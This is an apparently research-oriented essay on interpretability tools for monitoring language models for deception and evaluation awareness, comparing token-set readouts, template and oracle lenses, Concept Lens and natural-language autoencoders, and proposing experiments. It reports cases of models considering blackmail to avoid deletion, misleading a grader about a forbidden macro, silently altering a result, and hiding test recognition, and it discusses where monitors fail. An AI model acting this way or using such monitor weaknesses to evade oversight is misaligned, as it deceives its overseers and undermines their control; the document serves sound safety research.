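After reflection training, honesty words were more active and the model was more honest. This doesn't show that activating those words is enough to make the model more honest, because training changed the weights and may have changed other things that matter more. A direct test would be to add the vectors for "honestly", "truth" and the others to the original model and see whether its summaries become more honest. The main text reports no such test.

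The closest example of adding a set involves a much simpler concept. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a record of choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, naming both strategies in the prompt, and then answer with one letter. The readout at the end of the prompt contained "repeat" and "continuation" when the outcome was happy, and "switch" and "change" when it was sad. When the researchers replaced the strategy words found in one prompt's readout with those from the other's, the answer changed from A to B on the happy prompt and from B to A on the sad one.

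This is a good design because the answer is in neither set. Making "switch" more likely doesn't directly make "B" more likely, so the model presumably used the strategy to choose a letter. But each swap removes one set and adds another, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a set is enough to change the answer.

A similar test for deception would need a task with a short, checkable answer, such as reading a log that contains 14 failed tests and reporting the number to a user. Researchers would add the average direction of "secretly", "mislead", "trick" and the other tokens in the set while the model answers, and count false reports. As a control, they would add an equally strong direction for an unrelated set, since adding any strong direction may cause errors. To count as evidence of deception, the errors should also serve some purpose. If the model has a reason to look successful,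 a report of 3 failures suggests deception, while a report of 41 suggests that the added direction has impaired the model's ability to do the task.

The outcome could also show that the set represents something else. If adding it makes the model call the log itself fake, the set probably represents suspicion about the text. If steering works but ablation doesn't, as with the pun tokens in Qwen3.6-27B, the model may respond to the directions when they are added but not normally rely on them.

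### Splitting a concept vector into two parts

Completeness is the hardest of the four to test, because it requires an estimate of the concept that doesn't come from the token set. If $c$ is such an estimate, the set's vectors divide it into a part that lies in their span and a remainder:

$$c = VV^{\dagger}c + \left(c - VV^{\dagger}c\right)$$

If the set is complete, the first part should do everything that $c$ does and the remainder should do nothing.

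The split of general-purpose concept vectors described earlier is one such test, applied to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used gradient pursuit to approximate each vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of its variance. When the model had to name an item from a category, swaps along this approximation still succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the vector and 88 percent for the J-lens vectors of the items' own names.

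The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. This probably did not put the remainder at a disadvantage, even though it is almost four times as long as the 16-token part in the original concept vector. In a second experiment, the researchers planted a concept in the user's message and asked the model what it detected. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

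The remainder's small effect also seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers repeated the swaps while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values at every layer and position, the success rate fell from 5 percent to zero. Without that restriction, later layers can apparently rebuild the J-space part from the remainder. Removing a token set at a single layer may likewise have little effect, because the next layers can restore it.

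These results show that a small part of the vector controls what the model reports. This falls short of a full account of the concept, partly because the method favours this outcome. J-lens vectors are the directions that affect what the model says, which is also what the experiment measures, so their success is unsurprising.

A test on two-step questions is less circular, because the model never writes the concept in question. For each unstated middle step, such as "China", Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over prompts that hint at it in different ways and ask different things about it. They subtracted the average for all the middle steps and split the result with 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of its variance. Over 90 prompts, swaps changed the answer as intended at these rates:

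| Part of the vector | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector for the concept's own name | 60% |
| Sum of 25 J-lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part also accounts for most of the effect on this kind of reasoning. The remainder has more influence here than in the naming task but, as in that task, most of its influence disappears when the concept can't re-enter the J-space.

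Other uses of a concept don't seem to need the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the text contained a French sentence. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks, including those the swap didn't affect.

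The same could be true of deception. Removing "secretly" and "trick" might stop a model from reporting or reasoning about its deceit without stopping a well-practised habit of giving misleading answers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic if training reinforces it enough. A test of whether a deception set is complete therefore has to measure both deceptive acts and the model's reports about them.

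In these experiments, the algorithm picked the 16 or 25 tokens separately for each vector, from the entire vocabulary, so a fixed list of words will probably capture less. The experiments also used concepts with their own names, such as countries and sports, so the results don't show how much of a diffuse concept like deception a token set would capture.

### Steering without the deception words

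*Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a related method, which removes the direct effect of a steering vector for deception on deception words and measures how much of the vector's influence on behaviour is left. Gupta released a nearly identical manuscript, *The Depth of Deception Steering* (2026), in the same month. Both are self-published and contain definitions, proofs and predictions but no measurements.

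The vector $v$ is the average activation on prompts that tell a model to lie minus the average on prompts that tell it to be honest. Steering with such vectors can change how deceptive a model is. It might do so by changing a concept that later layers use, or just by making words like "lie" and "trick" more or less likely. To separate the two, Gupta divides the effect on the model's token scores (logits) into two paths. For a small $v$,

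$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx \widetilde W_U\,v + \widetilde W_U M v$$

Here $\widetilde W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation. The first term is the direct path, in which the residual stream carries $v$ unchanged to the output. The second is the indirect path, in which later layers read $v$, and the matrix $M$ describes what they write in response.

No steering vector can avoid a direct effect on every token. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, and its token directions fill the whole space. So the method covers only a chosen set of honest and deceptive words. If $A$ contains the rows of $\widetilde W_U$ for that set, the projected vector is

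$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. This is the smallest change to $v$ that makes its direct effect on all the chosen words zero. A milder variant removes only one direction, the average of the honest words minus the average of the deceptive ones. Single words can then still move, but the average gap between the two groups can't.

The last step is to steer with both vectors and compare their effects on a deception benchmark. If $\beta$ is the benchmark score, the surviving fraction is

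$$\rho = \frac{\beta(v_\perp)-\beta(0)}{\beta(v)-\beta(0)}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.40 without steering, 0.20 with the full vector and 0.30 with the projected one. Then $\rho$ is 0.5, meaning half of the effect remains without a direct contribution from the chosen words. Gupta expects values between 0 and 1 in practice, and plans to repeat the measurement with word sets from three sources: a handwritten list, a statistical comparison of honest and deceptive text, and a trained classifier. A value that varies a lot between sets would provide little information about the vector.

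The main algebra is correct, but the formula for a variant that weights some directions more than others is wrong in both manuscripts. It relies on an identity that doesn't hold in general. With a single row $A = (1, 1)$ and weights of 1 and 4, the smallest correction has components in the ratio 1 to 4, while the published formula gives 1 to 16. The error doesn't affect the main method.

The adjusted rows depend on the final activation, which differs at every position, while the steering vector is the same everywhere. It would be simpler to use the rows of $W_U$ multiplied by the normalisation's fixed scaling. A vector orthogonal to those rows can directly change the chosen words' scores only through the divisor that all tokens share, which doesn't change the order of those scores.

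$\rho$ is harder to interpret, because a high value could mean only that the set is too small. Projecting 28 independent directions out of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions removes only about 0.7 percent of its squared length. So unless $v$ is unusually well aligned with the chosen words, $v_\perp$ will be almost the same vector and $\rho$ will probably be close to 1. The projected vector can also still raise "swindle" or "bluff" if those aren't in the set. Gupta acknowledges that effects on other words may explain part of the remaining effect, and proposes to measure them. Projecting out random sets of the same size would also be useful, because it would show how much of the effect any such projection removes.

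Even with a perfect word list, a high $\rho$ wouldn't show that the vector moves a concept of deception, because $v_\perp$ can raise the same words indirectly if a later layer responds to it by adding "lie" to the residual stream. Using J-lens vectors as the rows of $A$ would remove much of this indirect effect as well, because they include a direction's average effect through later layers and on later words. The surviving fraction would then test whether a token set is complete. If steering still worked, much of what makes the model more or less deceptive would lie outside the set's span.

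### Comparing the set with its members and with random sets

None of these experiments shows that a set works better than one of its members. For the blackmail and reflection experiments, the main text reports no runs that remove a single token or a random set of the same size. One word family might therefore account for the whole effect of the 28 evaluation-awareness tokens. This is plausible because suppressing a single SAE feature also made the model identify the blackmail scenario as a test much less often, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

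In the concept-vector split, a single token did at least as well as several. In the naming task, one J-lens vector succeeded more often than a sum of 16. On two-step questions, one vector and a sum of 25 did practically equally well. This is unsurprising for concepts with their own word. It is still unknown whether a set does better for a concept without one, which is the question that matters for deception.

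Gurnee and colleagues did use random controls elsewhere. In one experiment, they compared removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position with removing random directions, and in another, with making random changes of the same size. A token set needs a harder test, because the model's MLPs amplify J-lens vectors much more strongly than random directions, so removing the vectors of any 28 tokens could disturb the model more. The controls should be the J-lens vectors of other tokens that are about equally active in the same prompts.

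### An experiment on jointness

Researchers could extend the blackmail setup to properly test whether the tokens encode the concept jointly. They would start with new scenarios that tempt the model to do something other than blackmail, such as falsify a safety report or hide a trading loss. They would use half of the scenarios to choose the tokens and the other half to test them. They should treat each word family as a unit, because leaving out "fake" shows little if "fak" and "faker" stay in the set.

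For each of the 15 families, they would remove that family alone, and then remove all the families except that one. They need both, because either result can mislead when members overlap or can replace one another. Suppose the unmodified model mentions the test in 71 percent of runs. The following invented rates show what different explanations would predict:

| How the model uses the families | One family removed | All but one removed | All removed |
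|---|---|---|---|
| Any family is enough for recognition | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| The families are near-duplicates | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| One family does all the work | 5% for that family, 70% for the others | 70% if that family stays, 5% otherwise | 5% |

The first case is the only one in which the set does something that none of its members can do alone. Someone who only removed families one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

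Removing progressively larger subsets shows how many tokens the effect requires. Researchers would put the families in random order, remove the first one, then the first two, then the first four and so on, and repeat this with perhaps twenty orders. If recognition stops falling after five families, the other ten are unnecessary. If it's still falling at fifteen, the set is probably missing members. Ordering the families by effect size would give a steeper curve, but the researchers would have to choose the order using the first half of the scenarios and measure the curve on the second.

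The random sets may include words that are active in these scenarios, such as "leverage" and "threat", and removing those could reduce bad behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. It would make sense to use control sets whose tokens are active but unrelated to the temptation, and to report sets containing words like "threat" separately. With 19 control sets, a token set that is no better than the controls has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

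Such an experiment is larger than the original but still feasible. Distinguishing a 71 percent rate of stated recognition from a 50 percent rate takes about 85 runs per condition. There are 51 conditions: 30 for the families, 19 control sets, the full set and the unmodified model. Together they need about 4,300 runs, compared with 360 in the original, and the growing subsets would add to that. Attempts are rare, so they need more data. Distinguishing a 7 percent attempt rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 270 runs per condition, so it's better to measure attempts only for the full set, its best family and a few controls.

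Besides stated recognition and behaviour, the test should measure the model's answers to an A-or-B question about whether the situation is real. If removing the token set stops the model's remarks about this but leaves its answers unchanged, the removal has mostly affected vocabulary.

### Checking a reading without a ground truth

These results do not establish that the tokens mean what researchers take them to mean. Researchers can compare a last-layer readout with what the model writes, but they have nothing to compare a middle-layer readout with. The words in a readout can also change with researchers' choices, such as which text they average the Jacobians over, what target they train a tuned lens on, or how they word a prompt that asks a model to describe an activation. When the J-lens and the natural-language autoencoder gave conflicting results about whether a model had taken a user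 to be Russian, there was no third source to show which was right.

Researchers can test a lens on cases where the task determines what the model should represent. For example, a model almost has to represent a spider to answer the question about the animal that spins webs. Researchers can do the same for hidden objectives with model organisms, because they know which objectives they trained those models to have. Success in these cases is good evidence that a lens can be right, but it doesn't guarantee that the lens is right about a new case. Deception also rarely requires one particular intermediate step, since a model can give a misleading answer without ever representing "I am misleading the user".

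A second reply is that the tests above don't require a true reading of the activation. "Removing these directions will make blackmail more common" is a prediction about behaviour, and it can turn out false under any theory of meaning. This answers much of the objection, but the blackmail result supports a claim about the directions without settling how to label them, since it fits "evaluation awareness" and "suspicion that a text is fabricated" equally well.

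To choose between two labels, researchers need cases where the labels predict different behaviour. One such case is a real phishing email, which contains fabricated text but isn't a test. Another is a plain mathematics benchmark, which is a test but contains no fabricated text. If removing the 28 directions makes the model more likely to treat phishing emails as genuine, the set also encodes suspicion of other people's text, and "evaluation awareness" is too narrow a label.

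A more ambitious reply defines the meaning of an activation from the model alone. One could cut off all information from other positions after the layer in question, run the activation through the remaining layers by itself, and take the top token at the end as its meaning. This gives a single answer without any outside text or prompt, but that answer may not be right for every purpose. A plan to deceive the user matters because it affects many later words, and this definition covers only the next word predicted at the same position.

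Behavioural tests can't single out one correct set either. As Gupta notes, Venkatesh and Kurapath have shown that large groups of different steering vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, and sparse decompositions have a similar problem. Two research groups could therefore validate different token sets for deception, and both could be right about the effects of removing their own set.

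## When a concept needs a phrase rather than a set of tokens

A set of tokens has no word order or grammar, so it can't show who is doing what to whom. If a readout contains "user", "model" and "deceive", the user may be trying to deceive the model, or the model may be about to deceive the user. Only the second case should set off an alarm, but every rule for combining the token scores gives both cases the same result.

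The missing information, called binding, is which concepts go together and in which roles. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates it with a readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight". The list shows that the three concepts are present, but not that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them. If the prompt also mentioned an ant, the list might include "ant" and "six", but it wouldn't pair the six with the ant. Similarly, "prompt" and "injection" could come from an attack hidden in a web page or from a prompt about an insulin injection. Gurnee and colleagues consider it plausible that models combine concepts into relations and assign them roles, in a form that the J-lens can't show.

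The position of a word helps a little. When "manipulation" appears in the readout as the model types false values into a file, a reader can guess who is manipulating what, but only by also reading the transcript.

A phrase needs its own vector, which has to come from the way the model processes the whole phrase. Adding up the vectors of its words ignores their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out.

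### The template lens

The J-lens has no vector for a word that is split into several tokens, such as "blackmail". The *template lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in an appendix, derives one from the activations just before the model outputs the word.

The researchers started with about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word itself. The researchers ran the model on them and averaged the activation at the last position, which gives one average $\mu_w(\ell)$ per word and layer. They then calculated the word's template:

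$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mu(\ell)$ is the average activation over the passages for all words. Subtracting it (centring) removes whatever the passages have in common, such as being prose that breaks off before a word. $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance of the activations, and multiplying by its inverse (whitening) gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot between passages. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The result is the linear discriminant direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output $w$ from other contexts. Researchers can use this direction like a J-lens vector, to read a concept, steer with it or swap it for another.

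The link to the J-lens comes from a result called Stein's lemma. If $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for any smooth function $g$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big]$$

Let $x$ be an activation and $g(x)$ the probability that $w$ comes next. The left side is then the average effect on that probability of a small change in $x$, which is close to what the J-lens measures for a single-token word. The average on the right weights each activation by the probability that $w$ follows it, so it equals the overall probability of $w$ times $\mu_w - \mu$. This differs from the template only in length. An average over passages can therefore replace a gradient, and it works for words with any number of tokens.

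The match is only approximate, because the argument rests on the same unrealistic assumptions as Yan and colleagues' regression formula. The difference matters for deception because passages that lead up to "blackmail" will often involve secrets and threats, and a template may respond to those even when the model is not representing blackmail.

### Tests by word length

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the template lens on the 126 multi-step questions where the J-lens recovered fewer concepts as their names got longer. The template lens put the concept in its top ten about equally often for names of every length from one token to four.

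The same pattern appeared in swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 of them with single-token names. In one example, the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven.

On single-token concepts, neither lens was clearly better. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and modestly better at swaps in this test, but better at readouts and worse at swaps on an earlier set of 50 single-token concepts. The samples are also small. If the 126 questions were spread evenly over the four lengths, a success rate near 50 percent at each length would be uncertain by about 17 points either way, so the template lens could have become mildly worse with length without the test showing it.

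The template lens has several faults:

- **Skipping ahead.** In early layers, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. The tuned lens does this too, and both methods fit a linear predictor of the output.
- **Weak predictions at the end.** In the final layer, the word that the model actually writes next is in the top ten only 67 percent of the time, counting only words that have a template.
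- **Words that appear everywhere.** A few words rank high on many transcripts where they seem irrelevant. The researchers simply removed them from the vocabulary.

Skipping ahead is especially a problem for a monitor, because a high score for "blackmail" could mean that the model is considering blackmail or just that it's about to use the word in a refusal.

The need for a list is probably a bigger obstacle than any of these. Each template takes a few hundred forward passes, so templates for 12,700 words take several million. Those words form about 161 million ordered pairs, and even if only one pair in a thousand were a sensible phrase, making templates for just the sensible ones would take more than ten times as much computing.

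### Generating the list from the prompt

An independent test shows how limiting the fixed list is. In August 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University compared the template lens with their own method, Concept Lens, on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports results on 2,400 prompts that each refer to a multi-token concept only indirectly. For example, one prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to get from "black hole" to "event horizon".

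The researchers gave the template lens 38,400 concepts, three times the original number, but the list still contained only 25.7 percent of the targets. The lens ranked the target in its top ten on 20 to 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Adding the missing targets to the list raised this to between 68 and 81 percent, so most of the misses came from gaps in the list rather than from poor vectors.

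Concept Lens builds a new list of candidate phrases for every prompt. It takes high-ranking tokens from a J-lens readout, such as "black", and has the model complete them with the original prompt in context, producing phrases like "black hole". To get a vector for a phrase, it prompts the model to remember the phrase and then gives it the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, give the vector. Because the sentence is always the same, anything unusual in those activations must come from the phrase. The method then moves the vector to the layer of interest and compares it with the original activation, ranking phrases and ordinary tokens together.

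As a control, the researchers tested whether these vectors preserve a word's identity. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They then derived a vector from the two pieces and looked for the closest of the 500 words' J-lens vectors. The closest vector belonged to the original word at least 98 percent of the time on every model. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces identified the right word at most 67 percent of the time, and only 23 percent on Gemma 3 12B.

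Telling apart phrases that start with the same token was harder. Concept Lens ranked the right phrase higher on both prompts for 19 to 26 of 37 pairs, even though the researchers had picked layers where its signal was clear. Averaging the words' vectors worked for 18 pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 22 for Concept Lens, but for only 7 each on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B.

On the full task, Concept Lens put the target in the top ten on an average of 36.6 percent of prompts with the J-lens, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens. The average was 54.5 percent with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that Blank, Bhatia and Nanda published in August 2026 to improve readouts in early layers. Failures usually occurred because the target never became a candidate. Swapping concepts brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16 to 59 percent of trials, against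 at most 10 percent for templates and 2 percent for random directions. Templates did much worse here than in Anthropic's tests, but the researchers designed the swap procedure around their own method.

Some of the phrases the readout favoured are abstract. Llama 3.1 8B answered that Noor is the youngest in both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but the readout favoured "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. No single token would show this as clearly. However, if the model sees the prompt when it generates candidates, it can list a phrase because the phrase suits the text, and only the comparison with the activation can then rule that phrase out.

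### The oracle lens

The *oracle lens* also has no fixed list of candidates, but it generates them from the activation alone. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 from two additional models. They first trained a reconstructor on templates to turn any phrase into a vector. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train the oracle, which receives an activation and proposes a set of phrases. The reward depends on how much of the activation can be rebuilt from the phrases' vectors.

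With $K$ phrases $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and a reconstructor $R$, the last step finds the weights

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K\ge 0}\;\Big\|h-\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i\,R(p_i)\Big\|^2$$

This is the sparse decomposition described earlier, with phrases in place of tokens. On transcripts not used in training, the sum explained an average of 31 percent of the variance of whitened activations at positions in the assistant's turns. Ten random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would explain well under 1 percent, so the phrases carry information about the activation, though they leave more than two thirds of the variance unexplained.

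The blackmail transcript shows the advantage of phrases over single tokens. At the word "as" in an email's sign-off, the J-lens showed only "black", while the oracle's ten four-token phrases included "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases connect the affair and the leverage to the executive. At the timestamp of the email that announces the system's deletion, the readout included "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The word "my" indicates whose deletion it is, which a set of tokens cannot do.

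But the phrases about blackmail have no subject, so "Blackmail him by revealing" fits a model that plans to blackmail the executive, a model that has noticed the opportunity, and a model that recognises what the scenario is designed to tempt it into. Phrases of 16 tokens at the same position contain "the blackmail attempt", but they don't distinguish between these possibilities either.

At most positions, the phrases are predictions of upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they are often comments on the situation. When the researchers had the model continue from the timestamp, it wrote things like "2 hours ago" and nothing about deletion, so the comment was not simply a prediction of the next words. Such positions are therefore good places to look for unstated reactions. The evidence is limited to nine example prompts, with the interesting phrases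 highlighted, and nobody has measured how often the oracle's phrases are wrong.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A *natural-language autoencoder* produces a whole paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the error

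$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-\text{AR}(z)\big\|^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. With this training alone, the models explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and joint training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. (These figures and the oracle lens's 31 percent use different scales, but Gurnee and colleagues also describe the oracle lens as considerably less accurate.) The information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two models, because paraphrasing the descriptions,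 shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

The descriptions can express relations that a token set cannot. While Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer, a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Here the model is the target of the manipulation, whereas in the transcript with the falsified score it was the one manipulating. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to indicate that it had used none. The descriptions called the variable a trick to mislead a grader, which identifies both the act and its target.

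They can also show when a concept appears. When Opus 4.6 silently replaced a calculator's wrong result, references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave a different answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

In such descriptions, many claims about the input text are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might mention a particular chronicle that isn't in the passage. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

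That pattern is a problem for binding, because the presence of deception is a theme but who is deceiving whom is a detail, and the descriptions are least reliable about details. The error rates also cover only claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries under instructions to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", which may be another source of error. The verbalizer may have learned to write that way whether or not the activation supports it.

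Two kinds of evidence support the descriptions indirectly. The first is intervention. In the case where a reward function favoured even numbers, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave the user's requested odd number more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. A similar edit, meant to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", worked only about half the time.

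Measurements of evaluation awareness provide the other kind. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens per response and counted a transcript if any description referred to a test. This happened in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it was being tested. Steering the model towards or away from test recognition moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried. However, in the blackmail evaluation the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own words, and they often didn't mention a test even next to a sentence in which the model called the scenario one. A description that shows no suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

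A description can also include knowledge from the verbalizer's own weights. To audit a version of the reward-model organism, the researchers initialized the autoencoder from the organism's weights. Its descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the organism had learned about the biases, whereas the J-lens showed only "reward" and "bias". The autoencoder's training text never mentioned that study. The activation may have encoded the study, or the verbalizer may have supplied it from its own weights when the activation encoded something related. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the organism has learned, but only information encoded in the activation shows what the model represented at that moment.

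The autoencoder, but not the J-lens, had indicated that the model took an English-writing user to be Russian before it read "vodka". In a further test, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies, which would explain the behaviour. Something other than "vodka" evidently triggered the switch, which somewhat favours the autoencoder. But the model might have represented the cue in a form it couldn't verbalize, in which case the J-lens was right to show nothing.

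### Choosing between phrases and token sets

The methods differ most in what they cost to set up and in how a reading can go wrong:

| Method | Preparation for a model with 27 billion parameters | List needed in advance? | Output | Typical false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token set | A J-lens | Yes, of tokens | Unordered words | An ambiguous word |
| Template lens | J-lens, 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 for text generation | Yes, of all words and phrases | Words and fixed phrases | An upcoming word taken for a current concept |
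| Concept Lens | J-lens and up to 0.1 A100-hours | No | Short phrases | A phrase suggested by the prompt |
| Oracle lens | About 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer | No | Sets of phrases | A plausible phrase with a similar vector |
| Natural-language autoencoder | About 580 H100-hours for one layer, plus initial training | No | Paragraphs | An invented detail |

An A100-hour is one hour on an A100, a common data-centre chip, and the H100 is its faster successor. The figures for the template, concept and oracle lenses come from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, which extrapolates the oracle lens figure from trial runs. The last figure in the list is calculated from a training run on Gemma 3 27B that took a day and a half on 16 chips.

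Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer invented details than an autoencoder does, because its reconstructor is frozen and every phrase has a fixed meaning. An autoencoder's reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer, so it can adapt to false statements that happen to be useful. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has compared the two methods' error rates. A token set can't contain invented details, although a person reading "fake" and "secretly" can still imagine a story that connects them.

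A token set is still better for routine monitoring. Scoring one takes a single inner product per layer and position, whereas an autoencoder that writes 500 tokens for each position of a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens to cover just one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. A token set also gives the same score every time, so researchers can choose a threshold and measure a false-alarm rate. The verbalizer's text varies between samples, and a person or another model has to judge it. Sets are convenient for ablation too, because each member already has a direction that researchers can remove.

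Longer outputs still need to be grouped. "Blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and" describe the same plan but share no important word. A concept has many more paraphrases than synonyms, so a search for particular phrases would miss even more than a search for particular words. A person or a model still has to judge which phrases express the concept. Templates are easy to combine with the earlier methods. Once their scores are on a common scale, a set could contain templates for "blackmail", "extortion" and "prompt injection" alongside ordinary J-lens vectors.

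Phrases are most useful before the set of tokens is chosen and after it has flagged positions in a transcript. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can read descriptions at a few positions and turn the recurring themes into candidate words for a set. Once the set is in use, the auditor can apply a phrase method to the positions it flags, to help establish who is deceiving whom. If the set flags 1 percent of the positions in a 10,000-token transcript, an autoencoder has to write only 50,000 tokens.

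Researchers could test directly whether it would get that right. They could write pairs of stories that use the same words with the roles reversed, so that Anna lies to Ben in one and Ben lies to Anna in the other, then read the activation at the final full stop and count how often each method correctly identifies the liar. A token set should do no better than chance, apart from any effect of word order on the scores. Replacing Anna and Ben with the model and the user would bring the test closer to what a monitor needs.
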